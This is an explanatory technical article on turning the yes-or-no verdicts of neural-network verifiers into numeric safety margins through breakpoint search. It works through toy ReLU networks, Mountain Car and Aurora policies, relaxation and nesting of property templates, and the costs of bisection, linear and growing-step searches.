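# From Yes-or-No Verification to Numeric Safety Margins: Searching for Breakpoints in the Properties of Neural-Network Policies

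## What does a neural-network verifier prove, and what does its yes or no leave out?

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about everything a trained network can output over a whole region of inputs, whereas ordinary testing checks one input at a time. The verifier normally returns a yes or a no. Breakpoint search uses these answers to produce a number. The user varies one figure in the statement, such as a limit on the output, to find the value at which the answer changes. The distance from that value to the one the user needs is a safety margin. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) named the search in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* and built it into two tools, Reinfier, which verifies networks and helps to interpret them, and Reintrainer, which trains them. Researchers working on image classifiers had long used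 the same kind of search to measure how much disturbance a classifier tolerates.

### Policies and properties

Yang and colleagues work on neural networks that control something. In deep reinforcement learning, a network learns from reward which actions to take. The resulting policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Seen from outside, the policy is a function N that takes numbers x and returns numbers N(x), always giving the same output for the same input.

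Mountain Car is a small, standard practice problem in which a car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. According to the *Mountain Car* page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of such problems, the policy observes the car's position, between -1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between -0.07 and 0.07, with positive velocities pointing right. The policy can accelerate left, do nothing, or accelerate right.

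One thing Yang and colleagues want from a Mountain Car policy is that it should not accelerate left when the car is at the bottom of the valley and already moving right at speed. Stated exactly: for every position from -0.60 to -0.40 and every velocity from 0.03 to 0.07, the action is not "accelerate left". A statement of this kind is a property, and it has the general form

*for every input x in P, the output N(x) is in Q.*

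P is the pre-condition, here a small rectangle of positions and velocities, and Q is the post-condition, the set of outputs the user allows. A constraint interval is the range a property sets for a single feature, such as 0.03 to 0.07 for velocity.

When a policy chooses among a few discrete actions, its network typically computes one score per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Q then requires the score for "left" to be lower than at least one of the other two. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the same encoding for a robot that must not drive forward when there is an obstacle straight ahead.

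### How a verifier reaches its answer

Verifiers usually look for a failure. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes the standard query, in which the verifier combines the pre-condition with the opposite of the desired behaviour and searches for an input that satisfies both. If it finds one, the verdict is Falsified, and the input is a counterexample, in this case a particular position and velocity at which the car accelerates left. If it establishes that no such input exists, the verdict is Proven. Much of the literature writes SAT ("satisfiable") for Falsified and UNSAT ("unsatisfiable") for Proven. The verdict is unknown if the verifier runs out of time, memory or numerical precision.

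A lucky guess can turn up a counterexample. Showing that there is none takes more method, because even the small Mountain Car rectangle holds far too many points to try. The usual method is to bound the outputs over a whole region at once, and a toy network with one input shows how:

*N(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1)*

ReLU is the most common building block of the networks that people verify. It passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose the property is that N(x) stays above 0 for every x from 0 to 2. The crudest approach computes a range for each of the two ReLU neurons separately and combines the ranges. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output cannot fall below 0.5 + 0 - 1 = -0.5. This bound is below 0, so it doesn't prove the property. It doesn't refute it either, because no single x makes the first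 neuron 0 and the second 1. The bound is too loose because the ranges were combined as if the neurons varied independently, when both depend on the same x. To tighten it, the verifier cuts the region in two and bounds each half.

| Inputs x | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | -0.5 to 2.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

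The output stays above 0 on both halves, and together they cover the whole input range, so the verdict is Proven. The second neuron switches on at the cut, x = 1, so the verifier could have got the same result by treating "second neuron off" and "second neuron on" as two cases. Real tools split inputs, neurons or both. Where a bound is still too loose, they split again, producing a tree of subproblems. The proof is complete once the verifier has proved the piece at the end of every branch. This method is called branch and bound. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best current tools combine it with tighter bounds, made of linear functions instead of plain ranges, and compute them on graphics processors.

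The tree can get very large. The problem is NP-hard, and Marzari and colleagues note that the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case. In practice, though, the winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within their time limits.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches a definite verdict given enough time. The method in the first row of the table is, on its own, sound but incomplete, because it returns "unknown" for a property that is true. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) likewise classifies methods that only propagate bounds as incomplete, while those that also branch can decide the property exactly, given enough time.

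Even if a verifier's algorithm is proven sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, although one early prototype accounted for most of the cases and the winner for only one.

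A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network runs in rounded computer arithmetic, so the guarantee may not hold for it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. They misled every verifier tested. Because these networks were deliberately built to do this, they show that the guarantee can fail, but not that it is likely to fail for an ordinary policy.

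### Never, eventually, and about the same

The Mountain Car property concerns a single decision, while other requirements concern behavior over time. Yang and colleagues sort these into safety (the agent never does something bad), liveness (it eventually does something good) and robustness (it acts much the same when its observations change slightly).

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a safety violation as a finite run that ends in a bad state, and a liveness violation as an infinite run that never reaches a good state. Amir and colleagues give an example of each property for Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Their safety property requires that Aurora not slow down at the next step if no data is being lost and delays are close to their minimum. Their liveness property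 requires that it eventually speed up if those conditions persist. One of Yang and colleagues' sample robustness properties requires the output to stay within 0.2 of its original value when each input shifts by up to 0.01.

A robustness property needs only one evaluation of the network. "Never" and "eventually" generally need more, because each action changes what the policy observes next, and the verifier has to know how. For Mountain Car the rule is public. With the actions numbered 0, 1 and 2 from left to right, Gymnasium gives it as

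*new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action - 1) - 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)*

*new position = position + new velocity*

with both values clipped to their permitted ranges. To check a property over k steps, a tool makes k copies of the network and uses the environment's rule to tie each copy's output to the next copy's input. It then verifies the chain as if it were one network k times the size. This is unrolling, and k is the verification depth.

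Raising k one step at a time finds any failure that occurs within k steps, but it can never rule out a failure at step k + 1. Amir and colleagues address this with k-induction, in which the verifier looks for a sequence of k steps that violates the property and starts from any state, not only from the system's initial states. If there is none, the property holds for runs of any length. If there is one, but it starts from a state that the system may never reach, the question stays open and the user has to try a larger k. All of this requires a model of the environment. Yang and colleagues say that Reinfier by itself can't handle random or unknown environments for multi-step properties.

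### What a yes or no is good for

Some requirements are fixed. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), one of its properties is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Anyone approving such a network wants to know whether it complies. A verdict of Proven establishes that it does for every input in the region, which no number of test flights could do.

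A verifier can also give evidence for its verdict. If the property fails, the evidence is a counterexample, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that anyone can check it by running it through the network. An engineer can also replay it in a simulator or add it to the training data. The evidence for Proven is larger: the whole tree of case splits, with a small proof at the end of each branch, which a separate program can check. Few users get such a proof today. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now, accepting a Proven there means trusting the tool.

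### What it leaves out

A verdict of Proven or Falsified leaves out how far a policy is from the threshold, which matters when comparing two policies or tracking one as it improves. If the output has to stay above 0, policies with worst outputs of -0.01 and -5 both get Falsified. Policies with worst outputs of 0.01 and 5 both get Proven, though the first has almost no slack. The toy network above has a true minimum of 0.5, so it would also have passed a requirement of 0.4 and failed one of 0.6 (at x = 0), but nobody could learn that from the verdict Proven.

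The same goes for the input side of a property. A Mountain Car policy that wrongly accelerates left only at velocities between 0.030 and 0.031 gets the same verdict as one that does so all the way up to 0.07. Yang and colleagues report that three of their four trained policies for this task failed the property, and their table marks each with an identical cross, so a reader can't tell whether one of them came very close to passing.

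The paper illustrates the problem with a policy in training that must satisfy N(x) > 0 whenever x > 0. At first, the strictest guarantee the policy meets is N(x) > -5. After more training, it meets N(x) > -2. The policy has improved a good deal, but checking only the original requirement returns Falsified both times.

A counterexample's output can be measured, but it gives only a minimum for the size of the failure, because a verifier returns some failing input, not necessarily the worst one. For the early policy in the illustration, it might return an input with output -0.1, and for the later one an input with output -1.9, and training would then seem to have made things worse. Amir and colleagues work through a toy network whose output should always exceed 5, with a counterexample whose output is 0, so the network misses by at least 5 and possibly by more.

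A counterexample also doesn't show how common failures are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives this as its reason for measuring the share of the input region that fails, which is a different quantity from the distance to the limit. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that proving no violation exists gives a formal guarantee, but reporting only that one exists is often "not informative enough".

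A branch-and-bound verifier computes a number but returns only true or false. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this number as the amount by which the bounded outputs clear the requirement, which the verifier uses to decide whether to split further. Reporting it would be of limited help, because it measures the margin of the bounds rather than that of the network. In the toy example, it was -0.5 before the split, although the network clears the requirement by 0.5. After the split it happened to be exact. In general, the verifier stops splitting as soon as every piece clears zero, and the number at that point can be well below the network's true margin.

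Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, gives engineers who specify robot behaviour a graded alternative to a yes or no. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that it includes a function that measures how much a signal satisfies or violates a requirement. That function scores one recorded run, but a safety margin has to hold for the worst input in P, even if nobody has recorded it, so establishing the margin requires a verifier.

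The user can find the missing figure by running the verifier more than once with different requirements. For the early policy in the illustration, the verifier returns Proven for N(x) > -10 and Falsified for N(x) > 0, so the verdict must change somewhere between -10 and 0. It changes at -5, which is the breakpoint.

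## What is a breakpoint, and when is there exactly one?

In the search that ended at -5, every run of the verifier checked whether N(x) > a for all inputs x > 0, and only a changed between runs. A property with one or more numbers left open in this way is a template, and each open number is a parameter. Filling in a value, such as a = -10, gives an ordinary property that a verifier can check. A breakpoint is a parameter value at which the verdict changes between Proven and Falsified.

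Yang and colleagues write their templates in DRLP, a small Python-based language they designed for stating properties. They use "breakpoint" for the whole property at the point of change and then read the number from it, which gives the same result.

The parameter can be, for example, the end of an input interval, a limit on the output or the size of a disturbance. The user's choice matters because some templates have one breakpoint, while others have none or several. A policy has a single safety margin only if there is a single breakpoint to measure it from.

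### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show all of these cases:

*N(x) = 3 - 2·ReLU(x - 1) + 4·ReLU(x - 3)*

The output stays at 3 until x = 1, where the first neuron switches on and the output starts to fall by 2 per unit of x. At x = 3 the second neuron switches on and outweighs the first, so the output then rises by 2 per unit.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
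|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(x) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the output must never be negative. The network breaks this rule exactly when x is strictly between 2.5 and 3.5, and its lowest output is -1, at x = 3.

One template, *N(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to t*, varies how far the input region extends. It is true for every t up to and including the breakpoint, 2.5, where the output is exactly 0. At t = 2.51, the region already contains inputs with negative outputs.

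Another example keeps the region fixed and varies the limit c: *N(x) ≥ c for every x from 0 to 4*. The region now includes x = 3, so the property is true if c is -1 or lower and false if c is higher, which makes -1 the breakpoint.

A third template slides a window half a unit wide along the input axis: *N(x) ≥ 0 for every x from s - 0.25 to s + 0.25*. The property is true as long as the window doesn't touch the bad stretch. The window's right edge reaches 2.5 at s = 2.25, and its left edge passes 3.5 at s = 3.75, so the template has two breakpoints, and the property fails between them. A user who tried only s = 1 and s = 5 would get Proven both times and wouldn't detect the failures.

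### Why the first two templates can have only one breakpoint

Yang and colleagues call a new property a relaxation of an original one if the new property holds whenever the original does. Suppose the original has input region P and allowed outputs Q, and the new one has P' and Q'. They prove that the new property is a relaxation if P' lies inside P and Q' contains Q.

Every input x in P' is also in P, because P' lies inside P. The original property is true, so N(x) is in Q. Q' contains Q, so N(x) is also in Q', and the new property is true.

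The argument holds for any function N, so it covers networks of any size. Proofs about ordinary computer programs have used the same step, called the "rule of consequence", since 1969. In the Mountain Car example, a policy that never accelerates left at velocities from 0.03 to 0.07 also never does so at velocities from 0.04 to 0.07. Any counterexample to the relaxed property is also a counterexample to the original. If the user shrinks P and Q together, however, the theorem gives no guarantee either way, because the property then covers fewer inputs but also allows fewer outputs.

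The properties made from one template form a nested family if moving the parameter in one direction always relaxes the property. Both templates produce nested families, because lowering t in the first removes inputs from the region and lowering c in the second admits more outputs.

Such a family has at most one breakpoint. Suppose that raising t makes the property stricter. If the property is true at some t, it is also true at every smaller t, so it can never change from false to true as t rises. Two or more breakpoints would require such a change, because changes from true to false and from false to true must alternate. Every t at which the property is true therefore lies below every t at which it is false. A sound and complete verifier's verdicts follow the same pattern if it has time to finish. If a tool returns Proven for a stricter member of the family and Falsified for a laxer one,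 at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

There is exactly one breakpoint if, in addition, the property is true somewhere in the range and false somewhere else. Checking the two ends of the range is enough to determine whether this holds.

On a bounded region that includes its edges, the output of a ReLU network is continuous and so has a finite minimum, which means that any output limit below that minimum is met. Shrinking the input region, however, may never make a property true. For example, raising a relaxes the property *N(x) ≥ 0 for every x from a to 3*, and the family is nested, but every region includes x = 3, where the output is -1. The verdict is therefore Falsified from a = 0 to a = 3, and there is no breakpoint. If the search continued past 3, the region would be empty. A property about no inputs is true of every network, so the verdict would change to Proven at a point unrelated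 to this network's behavior.

### Templates with several breakpoints

The sliding window has two breakpoints because neither of two neighbouring windows contains the other. Moving the window to the right drops some inputs on the left, which relaxes the property, and adds others on the right, which tightens it.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data*, make the same distinction for requirements on recorded signals. One of their templates describes a car that changes lanes and, within a given time, strays more than a given distance from its intended path. A longer time makes this easier to satisfy and a larger distance makes it harder, so the template forms a nested family in each parameter, which they call being monotonic. They note that a template can sometimes fail to be monotonic because one parameter appears in two places,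 and that giving each place its own parameter then makes it monotonic. The same change works for the window. If it runs from a to b, with a separate parameter for each end, the property becomes laxer as a rises and stricter as b rises. With a fixed at 2, for example, there is one breakpoint, at b = 2.5. Because there are now two parameters, the boundary between true and false is a curve in the plane of a and b instead of a single number.

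Yang and colleagues found a non-nested family in Aurora, the network that controls how fast a computer sends data. They slid a tiny window over two of Aurora's inputs, one measuring delay and the other packet loss, and required the output to stay within 0.5 of its value at a fixed reference input. The property held in a central zone and failed on both sides of it, so a line through all three zones crosses two breakpoints. The toy network has the opposite pattern, with the failures in the middle.

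Yang and colleagues also use the number of breakpoints to test whether a policy behaves sensibly, in what they call an intuitiveness examination. People would expect Aurora to be readier to slow down as network conditions get worse. They step through a parameter, such as the lowest level of packet loss in the region, and the policy passes if they find at most one breakpoint. Aurora passed on all four templates they tried. In each template, though, raising the parameter either shrinks the input region or loosens the output limit. The families are nested, so the relaxation theorem guarantees at most one breakpoint for any neural network, however erratic. Passing is therefore no evidence that Aurora behaves sensibly, though the breakpoint's location is still informative.

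Searching for a second breakpoint would be a real test if the user checked one narrow band of packet loss at a time with a sliding window. The search could then expose a policy that slows down at moderate loss but not at higher loss.

### What number the search finds

For an output limit, the breakpoint is the lowest output in the region. The property "N(x) ≥ c for every x in P" is true exactly when the minimum of N over P is at least c. It is therefore true for every c up to that minimum and false for every c above it:

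*breakpoint in c = minimum of N(x) over all x in P*

In the example, the minimum over 0 to 4 is -1, which matches. For an upper limit, such as N(x) ≤ c, the breakpoint is the maximum. In one of their Aurora results, Yang and colleagues found that the verdict on "N(x) < c" changed at c = 86 in a region of high packet loss, and they took this as an upper bound on the output there.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use the same fact in the other direction, turning every verification question into one about a minimum. They add a last layer to the network that subtracts the limit from the output. If the minimum of the extended network is positive, the property is true, and if it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. The sign alone settles whether the property holds, but Bunel and colleagues point out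 that a positive minimum is also the margin by which it holds. Their toy network has two inputs between -2 and 2 and outputs -|x₁ + x₂|, and the property is that the output stays above -5. The lowest output is -4, reached when both inputs are 2 or both are -2, so the property holds by a margin of 1.

Their method extends to requirements joined by "or" and "and", and this is how a policy with discrete actions gets an output margin. The Mountain Car property becomes

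*max(score for "nothing", score for "right") - score for "left" > 0*

The left-hand side is a single number, and its minimum over the rectangle of positions and velocities is the breakpoint.

For a growing input region, the breakpoint is the size at which the region first reaches a violating input and the property fails. If the region runs from 0 to t and the violating inputs are those between 2.5 and 3.5, the breakpoint is t = 2.5.

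Strictly, there is no first violating input here. At 2.5 the output is 0, which the property allows, and violations begin immediately afterwards. Mathematicians handle this with the infimum, the largest number that no member of a set falls below, which stands in for a minimum when the set has no smallest member. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, use it to define how robust an image classifier is at a given image x₀:

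*ρ(x₀) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some input within ε of x₀ gets a different label }*

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. The region around x₀ grows with ε, so the family is nested, and ρ is its only breakpoint. In the toy network, where the property is "the output is not negative" instead of "the label is the same", the breakpoint around x₀ = 2 is 0.5.

This number has several names. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues call it the critical epsilon, defined as the largest disturbance under which the network provably keeps the correct class, and list "adversarial radius" and "maximum perturbation bound" as alternatives. They distinguish it from the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest disturbance that does cause a mistake, but in theory the difference between the two is negligible. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural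 Networks* (2021) calls it the robustness radius and uses continuity to show that it is always positive if one label scores strictly higher than every other at x₀, because that label then also scores highest for all inputs close enough to x₀. The argument gives no lower bound on the radius, so the radius can still be tiny.

In both cases the breakpoint is the solution of an optimisation problem. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) treats the two as separate problems: finding the most extreme output for a fixed set of inputs, and finding the smallest change to an input that produces an unwanted output. It shows how a verifier that answers only yes or no can solve either one. Each call settles whether the optimum lies above or below a chosen number, so a series of calls can close in on it. For example, if "N(x) ≥ -2 on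 0 to 4" is Proven and "N(x) ≥ -0.5" on the same range is Falsified, the minimum is at least -2 and below -0.5. Breakpoint search works this way, though some solvers compute the optimum directly.

### The signed margin

The safety margin has a sign, which is positive when the policy does better than required. If larger parameter values are stricter, as with t and c above, then

*margin = breakpoint - required value*

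If larger values make the requirement looser, as with an upper limit on the output, the order of subtraction is reversed. The toy network's highest output between 0 and 4 is 3, so a requirement of N(x) ≤ 5 leaves a margin of 5 - 3 = +2.

The first verdict determines which way to search. Suppose the user requires N(x) ≥ 0 for x from 0 to 2. The verifier returns Proven, so the user tightens the property by raising t, the upper end of the range. The property fails once t passes 2.5, so the margin is +0.5. If the user instead requires N(x) ≥ 0 for x from 0 to 4, the verifier returns Falsified. The user then relaxes the property by lowering c in N(x) ≥ c from 0 until the property holds, at -1, so the margin is -1. The verdict can be read from the sign of the margin unless the margin is exactly 0. For example, "N(x) ≥ 0 for x from 0 to 2.5" is true and "N(x) > 0 for x from 0 to 2.5" is false, but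 both have a margin of 0.

Engineers who test control systems have used signed measures of this kind for some time. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from the signed distance between a point and a set, which equals the distance to the boundary when the point is inside the set and is negative when it is outside. They use this to search simulations of systems such as a car's transmission for the parameter values at which a requirement fails. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a requirement holds for these systems, so they can guarantee only that a given value fails. A sound and complete verifier for a network can provide guarantees on both sides of the breakpoint.

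Yang and colleagues use an unsigned measure, the gap, which is the absolute distance from the required value to the nearest breakpoint among relaxations of the original property. For the policy that should satisfy N(x) > 0 but satisfies only N(x) > -5, the gap is 5, whereas the margin is -5. The gap suits their purpose of guiding the training of a policy that still fails, but it doesn't measure how far a passing policy exceeds the requirement.

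### Input margins and output margins

The same requirement can have an input margin, found by changing the region, and an output margin, found by changing the limit.

| Requirement on the toy network | Verdict | Input margin (varying t) | Output margin (varying c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(x) ≥ 0 for x from 0 to 2 | Proven | +0.5 | +1 |
| N(x) ≥ 0 for x from 0 to 4 | Falsified | -1.5 | -1 |

The signs agree in each row because both margins start from the same verdict. The sizes differ and need not match, because one is in units of x and the other in units of N(x). For a network that steers a car from camera images, the input margin might be a change in pixel brightness and the output margin an angle. Strong and colleagues ask how far such a car's wheel could wrongly turn if every pixel were off by up to 5%, which calls for an output margin. They also ask how small a change to the image could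 make the network mistake a person for a stop sign, which calls for an input margin.

The two can even rank policies in opposite orders. If the output must be at least 0 for x from 0 to 2, a network that outputs 0.2 for every input has a smaller output margin than the toy network, +0.2 against +1. But the constant network never fails, however far the input region extends, while the toy network fails just past 2.5. Which is safer depends on what is likely to go wrong. The toy network is better if the system downstream needs outputs well above 0, and the constant network is better if inputs may fall outside the expected range.

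A bound on the network's steepness connects the two margins. If the output changes by at most K per unit of x, an output margin of m guarantees an input margin of at least m/K, because x must move at least that far before the output can fall to the limit. The toy network's slope is never steeper than 2, so its output margin of 1 guarantees an input margin of at least 0.5, which is its exact input margin. The constant network has a K of 0, so its input margin is unlimited.

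When a policy chooses among discrete actions, its output margin also depends on the scale of its scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the margin ten times as large but changes no decisions, because the same action still has the highest score. Comparing two Mountain Car policies by their output margins could therefore be meaningless, whereas a margin in position or velocity means the same thing for both.

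By default, Yang and colleagues' training tool, Reintrainer, varies the lower limit on the action when actions are continuous and the lower end of the first input feature when they are discrete. For Mountain Car the first feature is position, so the tool would raise the left end of the position interval [-0.60, -0.40] and look for the point at which the policy stops accelerating left. The user could instead move any of the other three sides of the rectangle of positions and velocities. If the policy still accelerates left at position -0.40, there is no breakpoint to find by raising the left end, because the failure always remains, just as no choice of a could make the toy property hold on the region from a to 3. The user would then have to move a different side or vary the condition on the output.

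## How does the search find a breakpoint, for one parameter or several?

The algorithm that Yang and colleagues use, FindBreakpoints, runs the verifier on one version of a property after another. The user supplies the network, a template written in DRLP and, for each parameter, a lower bound, an upper bound and a precision. With a single parameter, the algorithm works by bisection:

1. It fills in the lower bound, which turns the template into an ordinary property, and calls the verifier. It then does the same with the upper bound.
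2. If the two verdicts agree, or the range is narrower than the precision, it stops.
3. Otherwise it fills in the midpoint of the range and calls the verifier again.
4. The midpoint replaces whichever end of the range has the same verdict, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

Throughout the search, the property is true at one end of the range and false at the other, so the verdict must change somewhere in between. In a nested family it changes only once, so the range always contains the breakpoint.

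### Halving the range

For the one-input network from the previous section, the property *N(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to t* holds up to t = 2.5. With t between 0 and 4 and a precision of 0.1, the search runs as follows.

| Call | t | Verdict | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Proven | |
| 2 | 4 | Falsified | 0 to 4 |
| 3 | 2 | Proven | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 3 | Falsified | 2 to 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | Proven | 2.5 to 3 |
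| 6 | 2.75 | Falsified | 2.5 to 2.75 |
| 7 | 2.625 | Falsified | 2.5 to 2.625 |
| 8 | 2.5625 | Falsified | 2.5 to 2.5625 |

The last range is 0.0625 wide, which is below the precision, so the search ends after eight calls. For a starting range of width W and a precision δ no larger than W, the number of calls is

*2 + (⌊log₂(W/δ)⌋ + 1)*

where the 2 counts the ends, the part in brackets counts the midpoints, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Only the ratio of W to δ matters. In Mountain Car, the velocity interval from 0.03 to 0.07 is 0.04 wide, so eight calls would also locate a breakpoint in its lower end to within 0.001. Extra precision is cheap: making the search for t a hundred times finer, at 0.001, raises the count from eight calls to 14.

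The search returns a range, so the user has to decide which end to quote, and only the Proven end gives a guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe breakpoints as marking the strictest conditions under which the policy still satisfies the property, which here means t = 2.5. Their pseudocode, however, records the last property tried, which in this trace is the one at t = 2.5625 that the verifier has just falsified.

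The pseudocode also has no instruction for a verdict of unknown. If the verifier runs out of time at a midpoint, the verdict matches neither end, so neither end moves and the loop tests the same midpoint again. A working version needs a rule for this case, such as allowing more time or stopping early and reporting the wider range.

### Fixed steps and growing steps

The simplest alternative to bisection is linear stepping, which starts at one end and raises the parameter in steps equal to the precision until the verdict changes. Starting from t = 0 in steps of 0.1, the verifier returns Proven 26 times, up to t = 2.5, and then Falsified at t = 2.6, for a total of 27 calls. At a precision of 0.001, linear stepping would take 2,502 calls, while bisection would take 14.

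Linear stepping is worth the extra calls when the family may not be nested, because it can find several breakpoints. To count them all, it must run to the end of the range, which takes 41 calls for t from 0 to 4. Yang and colleagues use it to count breakpoints in their intuitiveness examination of Aurora. They varied a parameter from 1 to 100 and reported one of the breakpoints as 50.11. A full sweep at that resolution takes 9,901 calls. Bisection would have found the same breakpoint in 16 calls, since these templates form nested families.

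Both methods require the user to specify in advance where the search should stop. Often the user doesn't know, especially with output limits, because a network's outputs may have no natural scale. The general form of FindBreakpoints therefore includes a third kind of step, which Yang and colleagues call iterative search. It multiplies the parameter by a fixed factor until the verdict changes, then switches to linear or binary search.

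If the search for t starts at 1 and doubles each time, the verifier returns Proven at 1 and 2 and Falsified at 4. Bisection between 2 and 4 takes five more calls, for a total of eight, the same as before but without a preset upper bound. If the breakpoint were at 1,000, doubling would bracket it between 512 and 1,024 in 11 calls. The starting value can't be 0, because 0 multiplied by any factor is still 0.

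Reintrainer, the training tool, deals with the missing bound in a similar way. If a policy fails N(x) > 0, the tool searches for a breakpoint in N(x) > a with a between -10 and 0. If it finds none, it extends the range to between -40 and 0, and it keeps widening the range until it finds one. Yang and colleagues suggest quadrupling the width each time but call the choice "quite subjective". The property has already failed at a = -10, so the second search need only cover -40 to -10.

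This loop always ends when the parameter is an output limit and the input region is bounded. When the parameter is one side of the input region, there may be no breakpoint, so the tool has to stop widening its search before the region becomes empty.

Ren and colleagues also use growing steps in a branch-and-bound verifier, to choose how many case splits to make before computing a new bound. In one version, they choose the next number of splits using the size of the bound, not just its sign. They draw a straight line through the bound before any splits and the bound at the current depth, then jump to the depth where the line crosses zero. If the bound is -6 at the start and -4 after two splits, the line reaches zero at six splits, so they try that depth next.

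*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) describes a search that adjusts its step size. The parameter is the amount by which a feature of an image, such as its brightness, can change before a classifier changes its answer. The method verifies the range in steps, and when the verifier returns unknown, it splits the last step into smaller ones. A longer step covers more of the range, but the verifier is more likely to return unknown, which wastes the time spent on that step. The method therefore chooses step lengths to minimise the total time.

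### The shortcut through the counterexample

A Falsified verdict comes with a counterexample, which FindBreakpoints uses to shrink the range faster. In the pseudocode, the failing end of the range moves past the midpoint to the variable's value in that counterexample.

Suppose the call at t = 3 returns the counterexample x = 2.6. Any region that extends to 2.6 contains this input, so the property fails at t = 2.6, and the upper end can move there. The remaining calls are at 2.3, 2.45 and 2.525, and the search finishes after seven calls instead of eight. The saving depends on which counterexample the verifier returns. If it returned x = 3, the upper end would move only to 3, and this call would save nothing over ordinary bisection.

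Yang and colleagues don't define "the value of the variable". It needs a definition because the algorithm replaces t with a number before the verifier runs, so a counterexample contains only inputs and outputs. To keep the search correct, the value should be the laxest setting of the parameter at which the same counterexample still breaks the property. Which setting that is depends on the template.

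| Property | Counterexample | Failing end moves to |
|---|---|---|
| N(x) ≥ 0 for x from 0 to t | x = 2.6 | t = 2.6, the input itself |
| N(x) ≥ 0 for x from a to 4 | x = 3.2 | a = 3.2, the input itself |
| N(x) ≥ 0 for x within ε of 2 | x = 2.8 | ε = 0.8, its distance from 2 |
| N(x) ≥ c for x from 0 to 4 | x = 2.8, output -0.6 | c = -0.6, the output |

With several input features, the value for t or a is the coordinate that the parameter limits. For the output limit c, an output of -0.6 breaks N(x) ≥ c for every c above -0.6 but satisfies it at c = -0.6. The new upper end is therefore a bound on the breakpoint, but the property may still be true there.

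The search may never finish if the tool updates its range with the input at which a check fails instead of the network's output there. For example, in a search for c between -2 and 2, suppose the first midpoint, c = 0, fails at x = 2.8. Using the output lowers the upper end of the range to -0.6, but using the input would raise it to 2.8. The next midpoint would then be 0.4, which also fails. If the verifier returns x = 2.8 again, the range stays the same and the tool repeats this call forever.

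### When both ends have the same verdict

Bisection requires different verdicts at the two ends of the search range. The sliding-window property, *N(x) ≥ 0 for every x from s - 0.25 to s + 0.25*, fails between its breakpoints at s = 2.25 and s = 3.75. If the user searches from s = 0 to s = 5, the verifier returns Proven at both ends, so the bisection never starts. The printed pseudocode still adds a property to its list of breakpoints when the loop hasn't run, so an implementation has to check the end verdicts before reporting anything.

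Linear stepping can find the failures, depending on the length of the step.

| Step | Values of s tried | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | all Proven |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Falsified at 3, otherwise Proven |

With steps of 2, the search jumps over the whole unsafe stretch. With steps of 1, it brackets one breakpoint between 2 and 3 and the other between 3 and 4. Bisection can then locate each breakpoint to within 0.1 in four more calls per breakpoint, for a total of 14 calls.

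Any step shorter than 1.5 would hit this stretch, but a user can't know its width beforehand. A safer rule, which doesn't depend on that width, is to keep the step no longer than the window. Here the window is 0.5 wide, so steps of 0.5 leave no gaps between windows, and the search takes 11 calls. Every violating input then falls in at least one window, and a sound and complete verifier will return Falsified for that window. The search therefore won't miss a failure, but it can still miss a short safe stretch between two failures and so undercount the breakpoints.

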